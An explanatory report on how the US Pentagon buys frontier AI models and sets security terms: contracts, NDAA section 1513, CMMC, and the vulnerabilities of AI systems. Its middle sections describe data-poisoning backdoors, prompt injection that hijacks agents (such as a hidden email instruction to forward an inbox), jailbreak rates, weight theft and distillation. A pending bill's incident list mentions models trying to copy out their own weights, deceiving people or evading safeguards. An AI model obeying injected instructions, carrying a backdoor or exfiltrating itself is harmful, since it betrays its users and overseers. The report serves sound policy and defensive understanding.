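# Security requirements and government oversight for AI developers with national-security contracts

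## What governments buy from AI developers and how they set security terms

Governments now run commercial AI models on military and classified networks. The models come from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A ministry that relies on one of these models depends on the developer's staff and data centres, and on how well the developer protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Security requirements are the conditions a government sets on these matters when it buys, and oversight is the checking that officials and legislators do afterwards. The United States has the most law and the most disputes on the subject.

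### What the Pentagon and other agencies have bought

The buyer in the best-known cases is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), a central hub for AI projects across the armed services, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. The companies were to develop what CDAO (2025) calls "agentic AI workflows". An agent here is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) likened the planned agents to virtual personal assistants for mundane work, though OpenAI's award covers frontline warfighting as well as back-office work.

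A contract's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it, and the amount committed at signing can be much smaller. The War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a daily list of awards, values OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, of which $1,999,998, or 1 per cent, was committed at signing. Records in HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, show commitments of the same size for Anthropic and Google. Breaking Defense (2025) noted at the time that the four awards would total $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option.

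On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Level 6 handles information classified up to secret and Level 7 handles more tightly restricted classified data.

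The eight companies have different roles. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, supplies the Grok models, while Microsoft and Amazon Web Services mainly supply the cloud computing on which models run. Reflection is a start-up that had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, asked the Pentagon why it had chosen the company. Anthropic is not among the eight because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

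An agreement also does not mean that a system is already working. On the day of the announcement, a Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the eight companies were already on contract and others were still settling details. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or how much, if anything, it was paying. Neither side has published the agreements, but a lawsuit has forced the release of some records of the Pentagon's dealings with four developers, described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

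For everyday office work, the Pentagon uses a separate, unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. The platform had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, by the Pentagon's count. Google's Gemini was already on it when ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Civilian agencies can buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schedules for the federal government so that agencies don't each have to negotiate alone. In August 2025 the GSA arranged access to Anthropic's models for a nominal $1. A new agreement of 27 October 2026 replaces that offer with a 40 per cent discount on metered use, also open to state and local governments, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI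 deal* (2026).

### How this differs from buying a weapon

In a traditional defence purchase, the ministry writes a specification, a contractor builds to it, and the armed forces then own and guard the finished product. Very little of this applies to a commercial AI model, which the developer built for the public market, with its own money, before any official asked for it.

Some military versions do exist. Anthropic sells a line called Claude Gov, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early use of "military-tuned" frontier models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that, according to the released records, the Pentagon also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. But tuning adjusts an existing model,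 so if someone tampered with the original during training, the military version may well inherit the damage.

The developer usually keeps control after the sale as well. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes such an arrangement in the company's classified deal of February 2026. Military users reach the model through a cloud service, and OpenAI does not install it on "edge" devices, such as hardware in the field. The company runs what it calls the safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that screen for forbidden uses of the model, and it can update these classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff. OpenAI published this account while critics were attacking the deal, but it would have little reason to invent an arrangement that its customer could contradict.

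Updates are part of what the customer pays for. GSA (2025) advertised its Anthropic offer as access to frontier models "with continuous updates as new capabilities are released". A model on a service contract can change several times a year, and the developer decides what each new version contains, whereas a missile changes after delivery only if the armed forces order it.

Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers publish the weights and customers can run their own copies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the May agreements deliberately included open-source suppliers. Running its own copy gives the Pentagon more control over how the model operates, but none over how the developer trained it.

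Much of what needs protecting is held on company premises and handled by company staff, over whom the Pentagon has only the authority that a law or contract gives it. It also has less bargaining power over AI developers than over a shipyard that depends on naval orders. In June 2025 the full $200 million was about 2 per cent of the yearly revenue that OpenAI claimed. Michael has responded to the risk of dependence by signing up several suppliers, because he considers it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". This helps if one company withdraws or refuses terms, but it also increases the number of buildings and workforces whose security the Pentagon has to worry about.

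### Bills, laws, regulations and clauses

News reports often run together four things that differ a good deal in force.

- A bill is a proposal before a legislature. It binds nobody, and most of its text may change or vanish before a vote.
- A law, or statute, is a bill that has completed the legislative process. In the United States that normally means both houses of Congress have passed it and the president has signed it.
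- A regulation is a detailed rule that an agency issues under powers a law has given it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs ordinary purchases across the government. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds the Pentagon's own rules.
- A contract clause binds only the parties who sign it. If the company breaks it, the government's remedies lie mainly in the contract: it can withhold payment, for instance, or end the deal.

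Congress legislates on AI in this field mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. Because Congress treats it as a bill that must pass, members attach many provisions that might fail alone. The enacted NDAA for fiscal year 2026 has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The committee drafts for fiscal year 2027 also dealt with AI procurement, but they were still under negotiation in July 2026.

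Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI systems, building on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which the Pentagon checks its contractors' defences. The Pentagon must then amend DFARS "or take other similar action" so that the practices apply to contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI. Until it does, companies have no legal duty to follow the framework.

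The White House and senior officials also set terms through orders and memos. In October 2026 a Pentagon procurement official issued template wording for AI solicitations and contracts to carry out a presidential order on ideological neutrality in AI. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) describes the templates based on press coverage of the memo. The templates concern political bias rather than security, but a security rule could reach contracts the same way, through a high-level order followed by standard wording that contracting officers copy into their documents.

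### One purchase from solicitation to renewal

OpenAI's 2025 award has the most complete public record. It began with a program solicitation, which is an open call for proposals, and the HigherGov record lists the award as competed. The Pentagon then signed an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype. Anthropic describes its own award as the same type of agreement.

Other transaction agreements are contracts that fall outside the FAR system. Congress first allowed them in 1989, for research at the Pentagon's advanced projects agency, and later extended them to prototypes, to production and to the whole department. The two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper", in the phrase of GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress. Officials write in whatever terms they judge necessary. For a prototype,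 at least one of four conditions must hold:

1. A "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part.
2. All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
3. Industry and government share the cost in a specified way.
4. A senior procurement executive approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

OpenAI's record cites nontraditional participation, a label that can apply to large, established firms. GAO puts Microsoft in the same class, with $1.7 billion in such agreements over four years.

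Pentagon commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the defence secretary made them the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. Supporters say they attract companies that would otherwise be put off by slow awards, special accounting systems and worries about intellectual property. GAO agrees that they can, but has found a risk of reduced accountability and transparency. Some Pentagon programme offices seem to share this concern. Ten of 18 sampled weapon projects that used prototype agreements planned to switch to standard contracts for production, which officials said give them a better view of costs. The sample includes no frontier AI awards, and GAO does not generalise from it.

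DFARS is part of the FAR system, so the exemption means that its security clauses apply to an other transaction agreement only if the parties negotiate them in. If the Pentagon carried out section 1513 only by amending DFARS, the new requirements could miss the type of agreement it used for its frontier AI awards. The phrase "other similar action" leaves room to close that gap, for example by instructing officials to include the same duties in negotiated agreements.

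Most of the terms that negotiators obtained are not public. OpenAI has published passages from its separate classified deal of 2026, which allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The published passages do not require the company to protect its model weights in a particular way or to report a theft, though the rest of the contract may.

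Even after a contract is signed, a senior official must grant an authorisation to operate before the system can run on a Pentagon network. This is a formal decision to accept the security risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The office sponsoring the system first categorises it by the sensitivity of its data and selects suitable safeguards, such as access controls and activity logs. Assessors test whether the safeguards work. The official then reviews their findings and approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses it.

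This approval applies to a particular system in a particular setting, and a developer can benefit from an approval that another company obtained. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models had clearance for the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own award.

After approving a system, officials are supposed to watch for new weaknesses and review the system again after a significant change. Developers' frequent updates make this harder because assessors examine one version and users may soon be working with another, so somebody has to decide whether a new model is a significant change. The supplier also does some of the monitoring; under the 2026 deal, OpenAI runs the classifiers meant to detect forbidden uses.

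The last stage is renewal. By March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's prototype agreement from June 2026 to June 2027. The same record lists about $2.0 million committed in total and a potential value of $1,999,999, far below the $200 million announced. If a prototype succeeds and the agreement provides for it, the Pentagon may move to production without a new competition. It can do so under another prototype-style agreement or a standard contract, and a standard contract would include the DFARS clauses.

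Renewal is also when a government can most easily change its terms, because the company wants the contract extended. In a December 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to modify existing AI contracts to include the neutrality rules, where practicable, before exercising an option to extend them. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its rules there too.

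Governments use five tools to oversee a developer's security. Contract clauses set duties in advance, often backed by an attestation, a signed statement that the company meets them. Reporting duties require the company to tell officials about a theft, a breach or a disloyal employee. Testing lets the government examine a model directly. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does some of this testing. Exclusion removes a supplier, most drastically through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that the company endangers government systems. Disclosure gives legislators and the public enough information to judge whether officials are using the other four tools.

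## What makes an AI system vulnerable

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone steal, alter, disable or misuse an AI system. Many of these weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and badly configured servers, also occur in other software. Others come from the way AI models learn from data and respond to text, and ordinary security products often miss them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, publishes a vocabulary for attacks on AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images, by what the attacker is trying to do:

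- An availability attack stops users from getting timely answers.
- An integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked for.
- A privacy attack gets at restricted information, which can mean the weights, the training data or the documents that a model can open.
- A misuse attack gets around limits that the owner has placed on the model, such as its refusal to answer dangerous questions.

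Attackers differ in what they can reach. Some can only send the model questions. Others control part of the training data, a web page that the model will read later, or the model itself. This difference matters to a military customer because a closed network keeps out most people who might send hostile questions but doesn't protect against tampered training data that the developer collected years earlier.

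The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and creates no legal duty. It also leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy.

### Theft of the weights

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the owner's copy intact. The thief might be a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or an employee who already has access (an insider threat). If a foreign army obtained the weights of a model that the Pentagon relies on, it could remove the safeguards from its copy and search it for weaknesses in private. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers who know a model's weights can mount more powerful attacks on it, so a theft may make the model easier to hijack later.

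Encryption, access lists and activity logs help protect a model's weights. They help less against an employee whose job requires access, because that person's logins look normal. They also do nothing to stop a customer from copying the model's capabilities without accessing the weights.

Model extraction means sending a model carefully chosen queries and working out its structure or weights from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that exact extraction is impossible, and that building even a functional equivalent would take too much computation to be practical. But researchers have partially extracted commercial language models using only queries, recovering the width of their internal layers and the contents of one layer.

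Distillation is a form of extraction that targets a model's skills rather than its exact weights. The attacker collects a large number of the model's answers and trains another model on them. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model without permission is an attack. Each query can look like one from a paying customer. Developers can cap the number of queries or watch for suspicious patterns, but motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around these measures.

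Two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. The bill would have NIST and industry agree on a definition of distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. MeriTalk reported that the bill went to the House science committee. The definition may be hard to write, because distillation may differ from heavy ordinary use only in what the customer later does with the answers.

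For theft of the weights themselves, there is a scale from RAND, a policy research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the attacker that the protection would probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Leading state hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations.
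5. The most capable of those organisations, in most of the operations to which they give top priority.

Under this scale, a developer that calls its weights secure has to say which attackers they are secure against. For a military customer, the step from level 3 to level 4 probably matters most, since foreign intelligence services are the thieves it has most reason to fear. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Under its May 2025 security policy, Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies but excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, which puts its stated goal close to level 3. It would take an outside test to show whether the company's defences meet that goal.

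### Leaks of government data

A model can repeat passages it memorised during training and disclose documents that a user or program has given it. Many office assistants use retrieval, in which a program searches a database for relevant files and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. Vassilev and colleagues explain that users can sometimes extract rows of such a database, or the text of a document, just by asking. For certain models, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the developers' hidden instructions.

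An AI model can reproduce text from its training data, and the person asking for it may be a hostile outsider or could equally be a colleague with a valid login but no clearance for the subject. For a military user, the leaked text could include an informant's name or the plan of an operation. Attackers who already know part of a text can usually extract more of it, and larger models are more prone to reproducing training text exactly.

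File permissions don't control access to what a model has learned from the files. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a restricted folder, traces of the contents pass into the weights. Anyone who can query the model may then be able to extract some of them, even without access to the folder. Deleting the folder doesn't remove these traces. To remove the data with confidence, the developer has to retrain the model from scratch or from a version saved before the data went in. Methods that adjust the existing weights take less computation but offer weaker guarantees.

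Differential privacy is a mathematical safeguard that limits what a model can reveal about its training data. Under the strictest definition, adding or removing any one record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. At an ε of 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, which is strong protection. But strong settings reduce accuracy, so practitioners often choose weak ones. The 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which in the worst case allows a factor of more than 300 million. Actual leakage may be far lower, and auditors estimate it by planting recognisable fake records in the training data and checking whether the model repeats them. Differential privacy protects only the data, so a thief can still extract the model.

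### Tampering with the model or its data

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that it later misbehaves. The hardest result to detect is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, known as the trigger. A model with a backdoor could pass months of acceptance tests, then write faulty code or misreport a document when the trigger appears. Anyone who can publish text on web pages that developers collect could poison the data, as could contractors who write training examples and the developer's own staff.

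Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data, 0.1 per cent in one experiment. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), that share would be 260 million tokens, so large models looked hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. These documents were designed to teach the model a simple backdoor that would make it produce gibberish when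 it encountered the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The team measured the damage by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably degraded text, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

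The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds. There the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This finding is directly relevant to commercial models fine-tuned for military use. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning as "arguably more accessible" to attackers than the initial training.

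These experiments did not show that an outsider can plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial frontier model. The backdoors were simple, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Developers also give their models safety training after the main training run, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive a realistic version of it. When they trained another model to switch from English to German at a trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Still, buyers can no longer assume that a huge training set will dilute poisoned data enough to make it harmless.

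Someone with access to the finished weights can alter the model directly, without tampering with its training data. Researchers have found that a backdoor planted this way can persist after a customer fine-tunes the model.

Malware scanners may miss a poisoned model because they look for hostile code, and the only unusual thing in the model may be its numerical weights. A cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, can confirm that a dataset has not changed since its publisher released it, but not that the data was sound to begin with. Filters may catch some poisoned documents, though Vassilev and colleagues consider this very difficult in a large collection. They suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding system to limit the harm the model's output can do.

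### Loss of service

A unit that plans its supplies with a commercial model will have trouble doing so if the model becomes unavailable. The cause may be an attack on a data centre, a fault at the cloud company or a supplier's decision to withdraw. Backup sites and alternative suppliers help in all these cases.

A document can disable an AI model when the model reads it. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which hidden text told a model to carry out a long task before answering, to stop using its search tool, or to produce output that other programs could not process. Anyone who can get a document into the system could attempt this. Conventional denial-of-service filters look for floods of traffic, so they are less useful against an attack that may need only one file. A backup copy of the same model would presumably fail on the same file.

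Poisoning a model's training data can also make it fail at its task. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it reads a trigger phrase. An adversary could put such a phrase in a routine report and leave the model unable to summarise it.

### Agents that follow the wrong instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, with no reliable marker to separate them. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an officer might ask an agent to go through a month of emails from suppliers and list the late deliveries. One email could contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the agent might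 follow it.

An attacker can hijack an AI agent without access to the model by putting text where the agent will find it. The victim is usually the agent's own user. Few strangers can plant such text on a classified network, although reports and messages from outside presumably still arrive there. A hijacked agent with the right tools can send out files or run harmful code. Firewalls and login systems tend to miss the attack because the agent is an authorised program using permissions that its user gave it.

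CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. That averages about 19,000 attempts per model, so a single failure would not prove much about everyday risk. But an attacker may need only one success and can easily keep trying. After earlier experiments, CAISI had noted that testing an attack several times may give a more realistic result than testing it once.

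The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. The Pentagon has several suppliers, so an attack developed against its most robust model may also work on the others.

Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over text from other sources, and they add filters to detect injected commands. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that no current measure gives full protection. They suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed. For example, designers could divide the work among models with different permissions, so that the model that reads outside email cannot also send files.

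### What the law counts as a risk

Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, uses broader and older language than NIST. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, the Pentagon's security framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of AI security. The section then names several risks:

- insider threats and other risks to and from the Pentagon's own workforce;
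- supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning;
- adversarial tampering with AI systems;
- unintended exposure or theft of AI systems or data.

The law extends to model weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a model, so it covers much of what a developer keeps on its own premises. It explicitly lists theft, leaks and poisoning, but not loss of service or prompt injection. Its workforce item mentions the Pentagon's staff but not the developer's. However, the phrase "all relevant aspects" is broad enough to include all three omissions.

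The section does not define tampering. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), interprets it as the deliberate compromise of hardware, software, data or processes. It is unclear whether hijacking an agent fits this definition, since the attacker only sends the model an email and leaves the model unchanged. The answer could matter because the law ties the strictness of the framework to the danger of a system "being stolen or tampered with".

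A pending bill is more specific. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, is a proposal that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026 and that went to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not enact it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The bill defines seven kinds of "covered incident", which would trigger its reporting duties:

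1. Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them. This includes a model's own attempts to copy its weights out, and credible evidence of attempts or serious weaknesses.
2. Attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain or influence sensitive information, systems or intellectual property related to AI, including through insiders or staff who hide their affiliations.
3. A compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain that could reasonably affect the model supplied to the Pentagon.
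4. Poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, saved versions of a model, its standing instructions, safety filters, monitoring, tests or update systems.
5. The discovery of a serious vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls.
6. "Materially concerning model behavior" that the developer had not already disclosed to the Pentagon.
7. Any other incident for which the defence secretary decides that timely notice is necessary.

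The definition of "incident" covers not only events that have happened but also weaknesses that a company's own engineers find before anyone exploits them. Reporting these weaknesses would give the Pentagon early warning, but developers may complain about the volume of reports, because complex software always contains flaws and the definition doesn't specify how serious a flaw must be to count as "material".

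The sixth item goes furthest beyond conventional security. Its examples include deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. They also include a materially increased capability for cyber offence, which developers may well aim for when they improve a model at programming. A new release could therefore count as an incident, without any attacker or malfunction, because it is better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. An improvement disclosed to the Pentagon beforehand would fall outside the definition.

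The list still does not clearly cover an ordinary outage, unless the outage results from a supply chain compromise or the secretary asks for notice. It also does not clearly cover a model accidentally disclosing one official's files to another, unless an access control has failed.

### Four meanings of "insecure"

Officials call an AI system "insecure" if it is open to attack, is unreliable, can do harm, or comes from a supplier the government distrusts. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has drawn all four complaints. Much of the evidence comes from a CAISI evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised the results on 30 September 2025.

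Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions they came across during a task. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The announcement that reported this ratio didn't include the underlying rates, so it doesn't show how often either group failed. Customers can reduce the risk by limiting what the model's agents may read and do.

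An AI system can be **unreliable**, giving a general bad advice with no attacker involved. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested DeepSeek and other language models and warned that off-the-shelf models show "inconsistent and often escalatory decision preferences" in crisis scenarios. This warning applies to American products as well. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The remedies are testing, tuning and human review; better access controls would not help.

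One concern is how much harm a user could do with a model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The danger also depends on how useful the answers are. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, so the American models were more dangerous in terms of capability alone.

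An AI system can be considered vulnerable because its supplier is distrusted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation of DeepSeek's models as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase. The distrust concerns who controls the company and what its government could demand of it, and these concerns also contributed to official bans on DeepSeek. Benchmark results cannot remove this distrust, because a DeepSeek model that resisted every attack in the test would still come from the same supplier.

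Critics say the evaluation mixed the last of these complaints with the others. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a personal blog post, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. The published findings include no such allegations. They describe weak resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks, which Hartford's point about backdoors does not address. His complaint about framing is stronger, since the same announcement declares that "American AI dominates" and calls reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

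CAISI has since evaluated newer Chinese models, and the results have been less uniform. In May, CAISI (2026) released a summary of its tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which covers ability and cost but gives no results for hijacking or jailbreaks. The summary places the model about eight months behind the leading American ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports security tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. CAISI placed hostile instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and task. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A model's Chinese origin is therefore a poor guide to how easily outsiders can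 hijack it. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working attacks on software.

CAISI tested the American models through their developers' cloud services, with the companies' protective filters switched on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. Only the American scores therefore include the effect of a company's filters. CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese models through their companies' services might have produced different results, especially on security. Testing the model alone is fair for a ministry that plans to run its own copy of an open-weight model, because it would have to supply its own filters. The ministry would also have to control who can modify the copy, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals.

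## Security rules for AI in defence contracts

The Pentagon's security rules for contractors protect the government's own information, such as the drawings it sends to a company that makes aircraft parts. A frontier AI developer may hold some such information, but its most valuable asset is a set of model weights that it produced itself. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to create security rules for AI suppliers that build on CMMC, its existing scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity. Seven months later the Pentagon suspended the most demanding parts of CMMC.

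### What contractors must protect

The basic duty comes from clause DFARS 252.204-7012. A company that accepts it must provide "adequate security" on every unclassified system where it processes, stores or transmits "covered defense information", according to the June 2026 text in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). In practice, the company must meet 110 requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171, covering areas such as access control, system monitoring and incident response.

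Most covered defense information is controlled unclassified information (CUI). This is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, such as technical drawings and specifications. Federal contract information is a less sensitive category that includes most non-public information a company receives from the government, or produces for it, under a contract.

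An AI developer takes on the duty when military material reaches its unclassified systems. For example, an officer's question to a model might quote a restricted manual, or the Pentagon might supply controlled maintenance records for fine-tuning. It is less clear whether a model's weights count as CUI. A general model built for the public market doesn't become CUI just because soldiers use it, but a version tuned for the military might, because the DFARS definition includes technical information with a military application whose circulation the government restricts. DFARS lists data sets and source code as examples of technical information but doesn't mention model weights, so the answer may depend largely on whether the Pentagon marks a tuned model as controlled. A model fine-tuned on CUI may also repeat parts of it, which is a practical reason to guard the weights as carefully as the training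 data.

Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items do not include the clause. Under the FAR, such an item is a supply that a company sells in quantity to the public and offers to the government unmodified. An ordinary chatbot subscription fits part of this definition, but it looks more like a service than a supply. A model tuned for military use would not qualify because the developer has modified it.

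CMMC does not apply to companies' classified systems, which fall under the National Industrial Security Program. A developer may therefore follow strict rules on the classified network where its model runs and much looser ones on the systems where it trained the model, which are presumably unclassified.

### Who checks, and at what level

CMMC lets the Pentagon verify that companies protect its information. The Department of War's *About CMMC* describes the two lower levels. According to SecurityWeek, Level 3 is for CUI that needs protection from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, patient hacking groups, many of them working for states.

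| | Information | Requirements | Who assesses, as planned | During the current pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year | The company, every year |
| Level 2 | CUI | 110 from SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited private firm, every three years | The company, every three years |
| Level 3 | CUI that advanced hacking groups may target | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years | The Pentagon may not require this assessment |

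The basic safeguards at Level 1 include limiting system access to authorised users, controlling physical access and guarding against malicious code. The Pentagon keeps assessment results for each level in a database. Contracting officers may not award or extend a contract that requires a CMMC level unless the company has a current result in the database at that level or higher. A company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

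### Why the second phase did not begin

The Pentagon introduced CMMC in 2020 and cut its levels from five to three the following year. The rule that established the programme took effect on 16 December 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025), and a second rule put CMMC into contracts from 10 November 2025. Under the original timetable, given in MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, Phase 1 began in November 2025 with self-assessments. Phase 2 was to bring in private assessors on 10 November 2026. Level 3 assessments were to follow in 2027, and the programme was to apply in full in 2028.

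The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, before it began, and set up a task force to review the programme. A July revision of the same Department of War memo told contracting officers to remove or revise the affected requirements in new and existing contracts. A further memo on 3 September ordered them to remove every requirement for a third-party assessment. This memo was a class deviation, which replaces the standing purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts. According to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026), a class deviation is harder to reverse than a simple suspension. The suspension was still in force when a House subcommittee discussed it on 18 November 2026.

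The suspension changes who checks a company's security but not what the company must do. A company that handles CUI must still meet all 110 requirements, though it now assesses its own compliance unless the government chooses to inspect it. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* warns against confusing the phases, which are dates in the rollout, with the levels, which depend on how sensitive the information is.

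The July instructions also apply to "agreements officers", who sign other transaction agreements. The Pentagon apparently expected some of those agreements to contain CMMC terms, even though DFARS does not automatically add them.

The Pentagon paused Phase 2 mainly because of cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, outside assessment accounts for about a third of the higher figure. Most of the expense would then remain during the pause, because firms still have to meet the requirements and document their work.

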